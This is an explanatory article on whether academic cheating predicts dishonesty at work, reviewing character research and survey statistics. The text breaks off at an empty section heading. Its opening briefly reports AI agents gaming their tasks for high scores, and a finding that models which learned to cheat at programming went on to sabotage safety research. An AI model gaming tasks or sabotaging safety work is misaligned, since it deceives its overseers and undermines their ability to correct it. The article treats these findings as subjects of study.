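# Does Academic Cheating Predict Wider Dishonesty? The Human Evidence and What It Says About AI Agents

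## What it means for cheating to predict dishonesty

People often treat cheating at school or university as a sign of how someone will behave at work, and some reporting of research encourages this. Newswise's *Does cheating in college carry over to the workplace*, a press release about one study, raises the possibility that the leaders behind corporate scandals cheated in college, and concludes that a student with clear evidence of academic dishonesty is a less promising recruit. HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, reported a similar message from a survey of 250 marketing students at two Californian universities, although that survey measured attitudes to cheating rather than cheating itself.

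Observers now make the same inference about AI agents that game their tasks, which means earning a high score in a way their designers did not intend. They do so because people usually see an agent on small tests before they trust it with larger work. Cawley (2026) makes the inference in a headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* quotes a blog post in which the AI company Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat at programming went on to worse behaviour, such as sabotaging safety research.

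### Dishonesty in one setting and in several

Academic dishonesty means breaking the rules of study for advantage, for example by copying in an exam, plagiarising or having someone else write one's work. Workplace misconduct means deliberately breaking rules at work, for example by padding expenses, falsifying records, stealing, or committing bribery or fraud. Both terms cover acts that vary widely in seriousness. Harding, Finelli and Carpenter (2006), in *Cheating in College and its Influence on Ethical Behavior*, surveyed 130 students at two technical universities, most of them with recent work experience. Their list of college temptations included homework and lab reports as well as final exams, and their workplace list included both misusing company resources and ignoring safety problems. They asked each student to recall one occasion when they felt tempted to cheat, and let the student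 decide what counted as cheating. This limited the survey to acts the students themselves saw as wrong, but two students who both admitted to "cheating" may have done quite different things.

A person can be regularly dishonest in one kind of situation without being dishonest in every kind. The philosopher John Doris distinguished stability from cross-situational consistency in *Lack of Character* (2002), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reports the definitions. A trait is stable if a person shows it reliably on repeated occasions of a similar kind. It is cross-situationally consistent if the person shows it reliably across different situations, including ones that do little to bring it out. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a temperate person, who eats moderately at restaurants month after month (stability) and is also moderate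 at home, at airports, alone, with friends, and in drinking (consistency).

A student who copies in every chemistry quiz for two years is therefore stable, but we can't yet infer that the student cheats on taxes. Predicting dishonesty at work from cheating on exams requires consistency, which Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, doubted. They accepted that people have "local" traits, tied to narrow kinds of situation, but argued that most people lack the broad virtues and vices we name in ordinary speech, including dishonesty. Their evidence came mainly from experiments on helping, in which small changes, such as the presence of a passive stranger, greatly altered how many people came to someone's aid. They expected the same pattern in other areas of morality. Whether it holds for honesty can be tested, and psychologists had been testing it on schoolchildren since the 1920s.

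The psychologist Walter Mischel and colleagues took a position between one broad trait and a collection of local ones. They described personality through "if-then" patterns, in which a particular situation prompts a particular behaviour. At a summer treatment camp, they found that one child would respond to teasing with verbal aggression where another would not, and that each child had a distinctive pattern across situations such as teasing by a peer or a warning from an adult. In this model, behaviour depends on how the person experiences the situation. An exam and an expense form look different to an observer, but they may be the same situation to someone who cheats whenever a rule seems unfair. Such a person would carry dishonesty from university into jobs where the rules seemed unfair but not into others, with no change of character.

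### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Cheats are dishonest people" can mean that cheats are, on average, more dishonest elsewhere than other people are. This is a prediction about groups, and researchers can test it by measuring cheating and other dishonesty in the same people, without knowing why the two go together. For example, *The relationship between academic dishonesty and unethical business practices* surveyed 60 MBA students and found that those who admitted to a wide range of dishonesty as undergraduates also admitted to a wide range at work. Even a weak link might help an organisation that screens thousands of applicants and can tolerate many mistakes.

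A stronger, causal claim is that cheating makes people more dishonest than they would otherwise have been. Preventing cheating protects the value of a university's degrees whether or not this is true, but it improves graduates' later conduct only if it is. A study that followed students from college into their jobs would help test the claim by showing whether the cheating came before the dishonesty at work. Harding and colleagues knew of no such study in engineering when they wrote. Even that order would not establish causation, because most people sit exams before they file expense claims, so someone who has always been willing to cheat will normally cheat at school first.

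The hardest judgement to support is that a particular student who cheated is a dishonest person, which is usually the judgement a disciplinary panel or hiring manager wants to make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* treats character traits as dispositions that hold with some level of probability, so one dishonest act is compatible with a generally honest character. Cheating is also common. Only 20% of the students in Harding's survey said they had never cheated during an average term of high school, so knowing that a student has cheated does little to identify who will later commit fraud.

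### Three explanations for a link

Harding and colleagues saw two ways that academic cheating could predict later dishonesty. Cheating might wear down a person's resistance to later dishonesty, or personal and situational factors present in both settings might explain the dishonesty in each. Personal and situational factors lead to different expectations about what happens when someone moves to a new setting.

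If the cause is a lasting trait, some people are readier than others to break rules for gain, both at university and at work. A strict employer might reduce misconduct across the whole staff, but former cheats should still be among the more dishonest employees. The link should last for years and hold between very different kinds of dishonesty. Preventing someone with this trait from cheating at university would not make them more honest at work. Newswise leans towards this explanation because the correlation in the study was so large, but lasting circumstances in a person's life could also produce a strong correlation.

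Incentives and norms are the main circumstances of that kind. The students in Harding's study named some of the same pressures in college and at work, including a lack of resources, the importance of success and the feeling that the other side deserved it. In both settings, they hesitated mainly because of conscience and the risk of getting caught. How often they gave in varied widely with the occasion. Of the students who recalled a temptation to cheat in an exam, fewer than 15% gave in, compared with more than 45% for homework. At work, fewer than 55% of those who recalled a temptation to falsify records did so, compared with more than 70% for improper use of company supplies. Different students recalled different occasions, so these figures do not show that the same person's behavior changes with the occasion, but they fit the idea that opportunity and seriousness matter. Peers may matter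 too. Students who believed that many of their fellow students cheated were somewhat more likely to have cheated in college themselves, but the corresponding link at work was too weak to distinguish from chance.

If this explanation is right, the link should shrink when the incentives change. A student who cheated on an overloaded course where their friends all cheated too should behave much like anyone else in a job with sensible deadlines, regular checks and honest colleagues. An honest student who joins a corrupt sales team should become less honest.

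Similar incentives in two settings can produce similar amounts of dishonesty even if the people who cheat in one are no more likely to cheat in the other. In Harding's survey, 37.7% of students decided to cheat on the college occasion they recalled, and 34.6% decided to break the rules on the work occasion. These rates would be just as close if the two groups had no students in common. Incentives can explain why the same people cheat in both places only if people face different pressures and those differences persist. That is plausible for someone short of money throughout their twenties, but less so for someone who had one bad teacher.

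The remaining explanation is habit, and it is the only one of the three on which the causal claim is true. On this account, cheating itself changes the person, perhaps because excuses come more easily the second time or because nothing bad happened the first time. Two students with the same temperament and the same pressures should then differ in their later honesty if only one of them gets the chance to cheat. The effect in a new setting depends on what the student has learned. A routine tied to particular cues, such as keeping notes up a sleeve, has no obvious use in an accounts department, so its effects should fade as settings become less alike. A general loss of reluctance to deceive would affect behavior in a much wider range of settings. In either case, more cheating should lead to more later dishonesty, and a long period of honest conduct might undo some of the damage.

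These explanations can all be true at once. A person with a slight readiness to cheat may choose a lax workplace, where the incentives are worse, and then get used to them. Surveys that measure college and work conduct at a single point in time will find a positive link under any of these explanations. To separate them, researchers need to observe the same people under different incentives or run an experiment that gives only some participants an opportunity to cheat.

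### How much a correlation tells

Researchers usually express the strength of a link as a correlation, *r*, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures go together across people. To calculate it, they convert each person's score on each measure into a distance from the group average, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of the scores). They then multiply each person's two distances and average the products. If people who score high on one measure tend to score high on the other, and low scores also go together, most products are positive and so is *r*. When one measure is plotted against the other, an *r* of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and an *r* of 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship. Because *r* is calculated from distances to the averages, it does not depend on the averages themselves. People could commit twice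 as many offences on average at work as at university, and *r* could still be anything from -1 to 1.

Correlations between 0.2 and 0.5 are easier to picture as probabilities. If a person is in the more dishonest half of a group academically, how likely are they to be in the more dishonest half at work?

If both measures follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, the answer has an exact formula. With no correlation, a quarter of people fall in the upper half on both measures. A positive correlation adds to that quarter, and Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, obtained the addition by integrating the height of the joint curve at its centre, 1/(2π√(1 − r²)), as the correlation rises from 0 to *r*. The share in the upper half on both is then

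1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π),

where arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is *r*. The statistical software company SAS gives the same result in SAS's *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities* and confirms it numerically. Since half of all people are above the median on the first measure, dividing by one half gives the chance for a person already known to be there:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

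| Correlation (r) | Chance of being in the more dishonest half at work | Wrong guesses per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 44 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 20 |

At r = 0.3, 60 out of 100 people who cheat more than the median student will also be more dishonest than the median worker, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. That gives a real advantage in predictions about many people, but it is a poor basis for accusing any one of them.

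Academic cheating is more informative about later dishonesty when it is further from average. Under the same assumptions, Meyer notes, a person's expected score on the second measure is *r* times their score on the first. At r = 0.3, a student two standard deviations above average in academic dishonesty would have an expected score 0.6 standard deviations above average at work, and about a 74% chance of being in the more dishonest half. But the spread around that expected score is still about 95% of the spread in the whole group, so many students who cheat heavily would be close to average in dishonesty at work.

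These figures are only a guide to scale, because records of cheating rarely follow a bell curve. Many people score zero, and often the record is just a yes or no. The median also doesn't separate honest people from dishonest ones, since even in a very honest office half the staff are above it.

The observed correlation also depends on how reliably researchers measured each kind of conduct. Reliability is how consistently a measure would rank the same people if it were repeated. In one kind of test, participants roll a die once in private and earn more money for reporting a higher number. A single roll is an unreliable measure of a person's honesty, because someone who reports a six may actually have rolled a six. A single quiz has a similar problem, because a habitual cheat may have known the answers that day.

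Random error of this sort pulls correlations towards zero. In the standard formula, the expected correlation equals the correlation between the underlying tendencies multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the underlying correlation is 0.5 and each measure has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.25, and the figure for the bet in the table drops from 67% to 58%. Errors that the two measures share can instead raise the correlation. When both measures are self-reports in the same questionnaire, franker people may admit to more on each, so some of the correlation would reflect frankness.

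Two single acts can therefore be weakly correlated even when the lasting tendencies behind them are fairly strongly linked. Researchers can look for the stronger link by aggregation, which means combining several observations of each person so that chance and the circumstances of each occasion average out. An employer who knows only that someone copied one essay has a single observation and must rely on the weaker correlation.

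## Tests that give the same people several chances to cheat

The Character Education Inquiry, which began in New York in 1924, was the first large project to test the same people's honesty in several ways. Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, ran it at Teachers College, Columbia University, with money from John D. Rockefeller. According to Fairchild (2006), a doctoral dissertation on the Inquiry's influence, American schools were adopting programmes to teach virtue at the time. Most educators assumed that a child who became honest in the classroom would be honest elsewhere too, but psychologists such as May and Edward Thorndike suspected that children only learned particular habits for particular situations.

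Hartshorne and May began with deceit because they wanted to study conduct that mattered in life and that they could measure precisely. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), they tested nearly 11,000 pupils, most aged 8 to 16, although not every child took every test.

### How Hartshorne and May detected cheating

Children who think someone is watching may not cheat, so each test had to look like an ordinary lesson, game or contest in which cheating seemed safe. The researchers also needed a way to detect the cheating afterwards.

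In some classroom tests, pupils answered questions in a subject such as arithmetic or vocabulary. The researchers secretly recorded every answer, then returned the papers at a later session with an answer key and asked the pupils to mark their own work. They compared the marked papers with the record to see which answers each pupil had changed. In other tests, pupils took one version with the key within reach and an equivalent version under supervision. A pupil who did far better with the key had probably copied from it.

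In another test, the researchers asked children to shut their eyes and put pencil marks inside small circles scattered over a page. Hardly anyone can do this well without looking, so the researchers used supervised trials to find the best score an honest child was likely to get, and treated anything higher as evidence of peeping. This method missed children who peeped but didn't beat that score.

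The tests outside lessons were similar. Pupils took a vocabulary test home with instructions not to use a dictionary or ask for help, and the researchers compared their scores with those from a test in class. In athletic contests, an examiner first noted a child's best result at tasks such as squeezing a grip meter or doing pull-ups. The child, now tired, then tried again alone and reported the score. At parties, children played blindfold games in which they could peep.

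The researchers tested for theft by handing out boxes of puzzles, one of which contained a dime that the children did not need for the task. The children returned the boxes to a common pile, unaware that the researchers could tell whose was whose. The researchers tested for lying with questionnaires. Some asked whether the child had cheated on the earlier tests, and others asked about conduct so good that a child who claimed all of it was almost certainly lying.

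### Why they concluded that honesty is specific

Most children cheated on some tests and not on others. The correlation between two tests of different kinds was typically about 0.2, so whether a child had changed answers in class was a weak predictor of whether that child would keep the dime. This figure became one of the main pieces of evidence against broad character traits. *Moral Character* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook edited by Bertram Malle and Philip Robbins, traces a central argument of Doris and Harman back to it.

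The correlations were much higher when the tests were alike. Copying from an answer key on one classroom test correlated at about 0.7 with copying from a key on another. When pupils took parallel versions of a test about six months apart, copying on the first correlated at 0.79 with copying on the second.

Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn to be honest or dishonest in particular situations, rather than having a single inner trait of honesty, and that the conduct carries over only as far as the situations resemble each other. Fairchild reports that May had already argued at a conference in Chicago in February 1928 that, if conduct is specific, schools cannot assume that training in one situation transfers to another, because habits transfer only between situations that "have elements in common". William Kilpatrick, a philosopher at the same college, still argued there for building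 honesty and other desirable characteristics into children, so that they would act rightly when the time came.

The results support a weaker conclusion than Hartshorne and May drew. A correlation of 0.2 is small, but the correlations between different kinds of test were mostly positive, which would be surprising if each kind of cheating were a separate habit. Measurement error also lowered the correlations, since some children who peeped will have gone undetected. If each of two tests had a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.23 would correspond to an underlying one of about 0.33. That is still far below what we would expect from the everyday idea of an honest or dishonest child.

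### Burton's reanalysis

In *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963), the psychologist Roger Burton reanalyzed the original data. He set aside the less reliable tests and used factor analysis to look for a small number of dimensions underlying the correlations between the rest. Children who cheated across the tests in general scored high on the first dimension, which accounted for roughly 35 to 43% of the variation in the scores.

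This is nearly the same result as Hartshorne and May's in different units, though the two seem to contradict each other. Low positive correlations are enough to produce a general factor of this size. If six tests all correlate with each other at 0.25, the first dimension accounts for (1 + 5 × 0.25)/6, or 37.5%, of their total variation. With no correlation, it would account for 17%, since each test would contribute an equal share.

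More usefully, Burton pointed out that the correlations fell gradually as the tests became less alike, which fits neither a single trait nor a set of unconnected habits. Burton proposed two ways children might come to generalise. They may carry over a response learned in one setting to settings that look similar, and they may also learn to group acts that look quite different under one label, such as "cheating", and avoid them all. If children generalise in the second way, those whose parents teach and explain the label should be more consistent than those who only learn not to copy in one teacher's class.

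Even if there is a general factor, it need not be a personal trait. Hartshorne and May found that classmates and friends resembled each other in how much they cheated. Some of the positive correlation between tests may therefore come from lasting differences in incentives and norms between the children's groups.

### Adding up the tests

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, several psychologists argued that the debate should have focused on averages of many observations instead of single ones. Seymour Epstein had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day's record usually predicted another's poorly, but averages over many days were often highly correlated. In 1983, J. Philippe Rushton and colleagues applied the same principle to Hartshorne and May's tests, comparing judging a child's honesty from one test to judging ability from one exam question.

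The calculation uses the Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of a total score. Take *k* tests, put them on the same scale so that each has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, and call the average correlation between them *r*. The variance of the total is the sum of all the variances and covariances, which comes to k + k(k − 1)r. Now imagine a second set of *k* similar tests, which correlate with the first set at the same average level. Each of the k² pairs across the two sets contributes *r*, so the covariance between the two totals is k²r. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the totals:

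kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Nine of Hartshorne and May's tests had an average correlation with each other of about 0.23. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of their combined score as (9 × 0.23)/(1 + 8 × 0.23) = 2.07/2.84, or 0.73. If the researchers had given the same children nine more similar tests, the ranking of the children by total cheating would have been fairly similar both times.

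Modern studies of daily life show the same effect. The handbook chapter describes work by Meindl and colleagues (2015), who asked college students over nine days to report how honest, compassionate and fair they were being. Reports from one point in a day correlated with reports from later the same day at 0.35 to 0.74. When the researchers averaged the reports in each half of the study, the two averages correlated at 0.66 to 0.97. These are self-reports, so part of the agreement may come from students' fixed opinions of themselves. A student's days also tend to contain the same lectures, friends and temptations, so the results are better evidence of stability over time than of consistency across different situations.

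Mischel and Philip Peake raised that objection to Epstein in 1982. They had observed conscientious behaviour in college students, such as arriving at lectures on time and keeping neat notes. Averaging many observations of the same behaviour made it look very stable, but the correlation between different behaviours stayed at about 0.13. A student's punctuality at lectures this month can predict their punctuality next month very well without predicting much about the neatness of their notes. Averages are therefore evidence about broad honesty only if they combine different situations, as the calculation with nine tests does.

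A total score can also be highly reliable when the tests that make it up are only very weakly correlated. Fifty tests with an average correlation of 0.05 would give a total with a reliability of 0.72, almost the same as the nine tests, but correlations that weak would not show that the tests all measured one strong trait.

### From a reliable total back to a single act

Combining the results of several tests makes it easier to predict how much a person cheats in total, but the correlation between one act and another remains 0.23 however many other tests the researchers give.

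Knowing a child's total helps to predict a further single act, but only up to a limit. The correlation between a total of *k* tests and one new test is r√k/√(1 + (k − 1)r). For the nine tests this is 0.41. As more tests are added, it rises towards √r, which is 0.48. Even perfect knowledge of the child's general tendency would not raise it further, because the rest depends on the particular test and the child's circumstances that day.

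The table shows these correlations as the chance that someone in the more dishonest half on the first measure is also in the more dishonest half on the second, using the same bell-curve assumption as before.

| Known | Predicted | Correlation | Chance of being in the more dishonest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | One other test | 0.23 | 57% |
| Nine tests | One other test | 0.41 | 63% |
| Unlimited tests | One other test | 0.48 | 66% |
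| Nine tests | Nine other tests | 0.73 | 76% |

The correlation of 0.41 in the second row also applies in reverse, from one act to a child's record over nine others. It is higher than the correlation between two single acts, so one instance of cheating is a somewhat better guide to a person's long-run record than to what they will do on any one occasion. This supports both Hartshorne and May's finding that one test barely predicts another and Rushton and Epstein's point that people differ reliably in the total.

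### Three paid tasks over three years

Hartshorne and May's tests differed in many ways. A better test of consistency in similar situations would keep the basic temptation the same and change only some of the details. Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (*Cheat, cheat, repeat*, 2025) did this with 1,916 people from varied backgrounds. They measured dishonesty on three occasions up to three years apart, using a different task each time: a mind game, a coin toss and a lottery.

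Vice's *Study Says People Who Cheat Once Are Probably Going To Cheat Again* describes a mind-game task. Participants wrote down a number from one to eight, then saw a random number in the same range on a screen. They received two euros if they said the numbers matched and nothing if they said they didn't, and nobody checked their answers.

In all three tasks, participants could earn a reward by giving a certain answer, and they knew the experimenters could not find out whether it was true. The researchers varied the size of the reward from one occasion to another. They also varied the type, so that some participants could lie for money and others to get out of tedious work. If people lied only when they needed cash, or only when they were bored, their behavior should have changed with the reward.

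The secrecy that makes these tasks tempting also kept Thielmann and colleagues from knowing whether a particular person had lied, because someone who reports a match may really have had one. Hartshorne and May, by contrast, could see which pupils had changed their answers. Thielmann and colleagues developed a new statistical model to estimate consistency without knowing who had lied.

Researchers can estimate how many people are dishonest without identifying any of them. Let *p* be the chance of a real win and *q* the share of people who claim one. Suppose that a share *d* would claim a win whatever happened, and that everyone else tells the truth. Then q = d + (1 − d)p, so d = (q − p)/(1 − p). The researchers know *p* from the design of the task and can measure *q*, so they can calculate *d*.

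Researchers can estimate how many people are consistently honest by starting with those who report a loss twice. Nobody gains by denying a win, so these people presumably told the truth both times. Other honest people will have won at least once by luck, and researchers can use the known odds to estimate how many to add.

Suppose 1,000 people play the number game, with a one-in-eight chance of a match, and later toss a coin that wins half the time. If 300 claim a match and 650 claim to have won the toss, the formula gives dishonesty rates of 20% in the first task and 30% in the second. The dishonest people in the two tasks might be mostly the same or mostly different. We would expect about 245 people to report two losses if lying in one task had nothing to do with lying in the other, and about 306 if everyone who lied in the first also lied in the second.

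Suppose 280 of 1,000 people report losing both tasks. An honest person loses both with a probability of 7/8 × 1/2, or 0.4375, so 0.28/0.4375, or 64%, were honest both times. The other 36% lied at least once. Since 20% lied about the number and 30% lied about the coin, 14% must have lied about both. This means 70% of those who lied about the number also lied about the coin, compared with 30% of the whole group.

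In this example, the correlation between lying in one task and lying in the other is about 0.44, but researchers can directly observe only the reports, whose correlation is 0.16. Luck decides so many of the answers that an ordinary analysis of them would make people look much less consistent than they were. Such studies also need large samples, because the results for no consistency and for the greatest possible consistency differ here by only about 60 people in 1,000.

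Using their own model, Thielmann and colleagues found strong consistency across contexts "in most cases". *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, a press release from Thielmann's employer, the Max Planck Society, adds that in all three tasks significantly more people claimed a win than would be expected if everyone had reported honestly. People who scored low on Honesty-Humility, a questionnaire measure of traits such as sincerity and fairness, were more likely to lie repeatedly. The researchers read their results as strong evidence that dishonesty is a trait.

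The differences between people persisted over time and when the reward changed, so a passing mood or a temporary shortage of money is unlikely to explain them. Thielmann and colleagues' estimate of the number of dishonest respondents across all three tasks (the mind game, coin toss and lottery) covered 796 people, fewer than the full sample. People who keep returning to a study for years may also be more settled in their habits than people who drop out, which would make the group look more consistent than the general population.

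The temptation was also nearly the same each time. Vice goes well beyond the study when it suggests that someone who skips the line at a grocery store would be willing to commit insider trading, since no task in the study resembled either. In the press release, Thielmann warns against generalising too freely from one situation to another and says that past behaviour never predicts future behaviour perfectly.

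### Two studies with different messages

Keller and Kiss (2024) reached a conclusion much closer to Hartshorne and May's. They surveyed adolescents in two waves and found that few cheated in both. They found no consistent link between dishonesty and the students' social status, cognitive ability, grades, disruptive behaviour at school, patience, age, altruism or gender. They concluded that adolescent dishonesty is more spontaneous and less predictable than researchers had thought, and that the situation probably shapes it. HUN-REN KRTK's *Keller Tamás és Kiss Hubert János tanulmánya megjelent* (2024), a notice from a Hungarian research centre, reproduces part of their abstract.

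The small number of repeat cheats is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on how many students cheated at all. If 20% cheat in each wave and the two waves are unrelated, 4% will cheat in both. If the correlation between the waves is 0.3, only about 9% will, even though students who cheated the first time are more than twice as likely as the others to cheat the second time. To judge consistency, we need to compare the number of repeat cheats with the number expected by chance.

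A student's readiness to cheat could be stable for years even though Keller and Kiss found no reliable link between cheating and background characteristics such as grades, age or family status. Disruptive behaviour is the most interesting of these characteristics because it also breaks school rules. If rule-breaking were a single broad tendency, disruptive students should have cheated more, but the study found no reliable sign that they did.

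In *How often do you cheat?*, Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024) found that a person's level of dishonesty was relatively stable across tasks, a result closer to that of Thielmann and colleagues. They gave 63 people three tasks: spotting differences between pictures, throwing, and a test of muscular strength. They compared what each person reported with what that person had achieved. Unlike Thielmann and colleagues, they could therefore measure how much each person exaggerated, much as Hartshorne and May could with their grip meter.

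A sample of 63 people is too small to establish how consistently people cheat across tasks. For a correlation of 0.3, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.51, which covers everything from almost no consistency to more than Hartshorne and May found between most of their tests. The tasks require quite different skills, but they all offer the same opportunity to cheat, because people report their own performance and can inflate it.

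### Similar situations and different ones

Much of the apparent conflict between the 1928 and 2025 findings disappears when we compare similar situations. Thielmann says in the press release that earlier researchers looked at dishonesty across very different situations, whereas this team chose three with the same structure. Hartshorne and May found low correlations between different acts, such as copying in class, peeping at a party and keeping a coin, but correlations of 0.7 and above when they compared copying with copying. Both studies found that people who cheat in one situation tend to cheat again in a similar one.

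The tests tempted different children. A boy who was bad at arithmetic had a reason to use the answer key, but might have had none to exaggerate his pull-ups. A girl who wanted to win a party game might never have thought of taking a dime, because she would have seen that as stealing. In the 2025 tasks, anyone who wanted the reward could get it by giving one false answer, whatever their abilities, with no risk of being found out.

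Modern tasks that differ more from each other give correlations closer in size to those between Hartshorne and May's unlike tests. *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* reports an experiment in which participants first decided, for each of 30 balls, whether to follow a placement rule that cost them money. About a week later, they reported die rolls for pay. Participants who had followed the rule more often tended to report lower rolls (a correlation of −0.29), as we would expect if rule-followers were more honest. The experiment had only 65 participants, so the true correlation could be much smaller or larger.

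Scholars still disagree about whether this amounts to a trait of dishonesty. Thielmann and colleagues think it does, and the handbook chapter likewise rejects radical scepticism about moral character. But Doris accepted that people have stable local traits, and a lasting readiness to tell profitable lies that nobody can detect could be one of them. Because the rewards varied, this readiness is broader than a habit of lying for small sums of money, and its link with a general personality questionnaire suggests that it may be broader still. Finding out how far it extends will take studies that compare truly different kinds of conduct.

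Most laboratory evidence on honesty comes from people who act alone and can't be caught, according to *The science of honesty*, a review by 37 researchers (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025). Outside the laboratory, liars usually run some risk of detection, and their lies often involve other people. These differences can change how people behave even on the same task. In one experiment the review describes, people reported die rolls more honestly when an observer could gossip about them to someone they would deal with later. Being watched by someone who could not gossip made no difference. The experiment compared averages, so it doesn't show whether the people who lied most under one condition also lied most under the other.

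The disagreement with Keller and Kiss is harder to explain. They studied the same adolescents twice and emphasized how unpredictable dishonesty was, while Thielmann and colleagues emphasized its consistency. Adolescents may be less settled than adults, or cheating may have been too rare or too poorly measured in the surveys to reveal consistency. A study that gave both age groups the same tasks and corrected for luck in the same way could decide between these possibilities.

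The appeal to similarity also risks circular reasoning. If researchers call two situations similar whenever people behave consistently in them, the claim that people are consistent in similar situations can never be proved wrong. Researchers have to say beforehand which features count, as Thielmann and colleagues did by choosing tasks in which lying benefits the person and leaves no trace. By that standard, an unsupervised online exam is more like an unchecked mileage claim than like a supervised exam in a hall, even though both exams take place at university. If those features are what matter, cheating on the online exam should predict false mileage claims better than cheating in the hall does. None of these studies tested that prediction.

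## Surveys of admitted cheating at school and at work

Tracking the same people from school into work takes years, so most researchers who compare cheating in the two settings ask people about both at once. In the most common design, students fill in a questionnaire about how often they have committed each of a list of academic offences and a list of workplace offences. The researchers add up the answers on each list and correlate the two totals.

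Randi Sims's survey of 60 MBA students, *The relationship between academic dishonesty and unethical business practices*, used self-reports of this kind. It linked a wide range of dishonesty in college to a wide range at work, and students who admitted to severe dishonesty as undergraduates also admitted to severe dishonesty at work. Nonis and Swift (2001) reused Sims's workplace questions with 1,051 students at six North American universities, according to *Impact of academic integrity on workplace ethical behaviour*, by Guerrero-Dib, Portales and Heredia-Escorza. *An Examination of the Relationship Between Academic Dishonesty and Professional Behavior*, a 2003 conference paper by Harding, Passow and colleagues, reports that Nonis and Swift found a correlation of 0.66 between dishonesty in college and at work. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a student in the more dishonest half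 at college would have a 73% chance of being in the more dishonest half at work.

Nonis and Swift's result need not contradict the correlation of about 0.2 that Hartshorne and May found between unlike tests, because a correlation between totals is usually much higher than one between single acts. Suppose that each list has eight offences and that any two offences, on the same list or different ones, correlate at 0.2. The formula for combined scores then gives a correlation between the two totals of (8 × 0.2)/(1 + 7 × 0.2), or 0.67. The link between copying one essay and filing one false expense claim could therefore be very weak.

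### One remembered occasion

In Harding's survey, 130 engineering students answered questions about one decision at school and one at work, instead of reporting a total. The researchers tried to make honest answers easier. The person who handed out the questionnaire left the room, and the students sealed their papers together in one large envelope. The researchers also worded the high school question to assume some cheating, asking how often it happened, though students could answer "never".

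Two papers on these students reach conflicting conclusions. In the conference paper, the decision to break a rule on the work occasion had almost no correlation with the decision to cheat on the college occasion (r = 0.059) or with cheating in high school (r = −0.045). But *Does Academic Dishonesty Relate to Unethical Behavior in Professional Practice?* (Harding, Carpenter and colleagues, 2004) described a strong relationship between cheating in high school and later dishonesty. Of the students who had cheated frequently in high school, 63.6% broke the rule at work, compared with 37.5% of those who had never cheated. The researchers called this a clear trend but acknowledged that the groups were too small to establish statistical significance.

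The groups were very small indeed. The published percentages and totals correspond to these numbers of students:

| Cheating in an average high-school term | Broke the rule at work | Did not break it | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Once | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| A few times | 25 | 11 | 8 |
| Frequently | 7 | 1 | 3 |

The figures of 63.6% and 37.5% thus represent seven students out of eleven and three out of eight. If cheating in high school made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in four.

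The near-zero correlation is just as fragile, because it depends on how the answers are scored. With high-school cheating scored in equal steps, the table gives exactly −0.045 if the workplace answers are scored 1 for students who broke the rule, 2 for those who didn't, and 3 for those who did something else. This scoring treats "something else" as the most honest answer. It may sometimes have been, since Harding and colleagues suggest that a student could have reported a colleague who proposed the offence, but the label covers any other course of action. Leaving those students out gives a correlation of 0.27 between cheating in high school and breaking the rule at work, and counting them as not having broken the rule gives 0.15.

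If the researchers scored the work decision in the same way when they compared it with the college decision, the correlation of 0.059 is hard to interpret too. Judging by its reported significance level, it also comes from only about 70 students, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.29. Of the full sample, 43.8% gave no answer about their decision at work. Some may have been hiding an offence, although Harding and colleagues note that many students skipped other questions too. The survey is too small and missing too many answers to show whether dishonesty carries over from college to work.

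### Combining the surveys

In 2012, Nathan Kuncel and other researchers at the University of Minnesota announced a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) covering more than 1,500 people. The public summaries give no correlation, although Newswise describes the relationship as "very large". If the meta-analysis included Nonis and Swift's survey, as its subject suggests, that survey's 1,051 participants could make up as much as 70% of the total.

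Many of the offences were minor, according to Business Standard's *Kids who cheat likely to become deceitful adults* (2012). They included widening the margins to make a paper look longer and taking long lunches at work. Several academic offences also closely matched workplace ones. Students reported on giving false reasons for missing class and for missing work, and on writing papers for other students and reports for co-workers. Hartshorne and May's results suggest that acts this similar would have fairly high correlations. Only one workplace offence listed in the article, the false expense report, resembles fraud, so a strong overall link need not mean that academic cheating predicts serious crime.

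Kuncel was surprised that the relationship was so strong, given that people are often unwilling to report such behaviour. Hiding offences at random would weaken the correlation, but it can look stronger than it is if some people are more willing than others to admit offences both at school and at work.

*The carryover effects of college dishonesty on the professional workplace dishonest behaviors* (2021), a systematic review in the journal *Cogent Education*, covers 18 studies published since 2000, with 6,223 participants in seven countries. The reviewers chose them from 289 papers they found in four databases. All but one of the 18 reported an association between dishonesty in college and at work. The exception, by Martin and colleagues (2009), measured actual plagiarism instead of relying on students' own accounts.

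The agreement among the other 17 papers is weaker evidence than it seems. Nearly all the papers relied on self-report, as the reviewers acknowledge, so the same bias could affect most of them. The reviewers also summarized the findings in prose without calculating an average effect, so a paper with a tiny correlation could count as support just as one with a large correlation did. They included only peer-reviewed papers in English, so they may have missed studies that found no link and were never published in a journal.

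Some of the review's evidence is also only indirectly relevant to the question. For example, it cites Bernardi and colleagues (2015) for the finding that students who had cheated before expected to cheat again, which is a prediction about their own behavior. It also includes Lucas and Friedrich (2005), who compared admitted cheating with scores on integrity tests that employers use.

### Opinions about cheating

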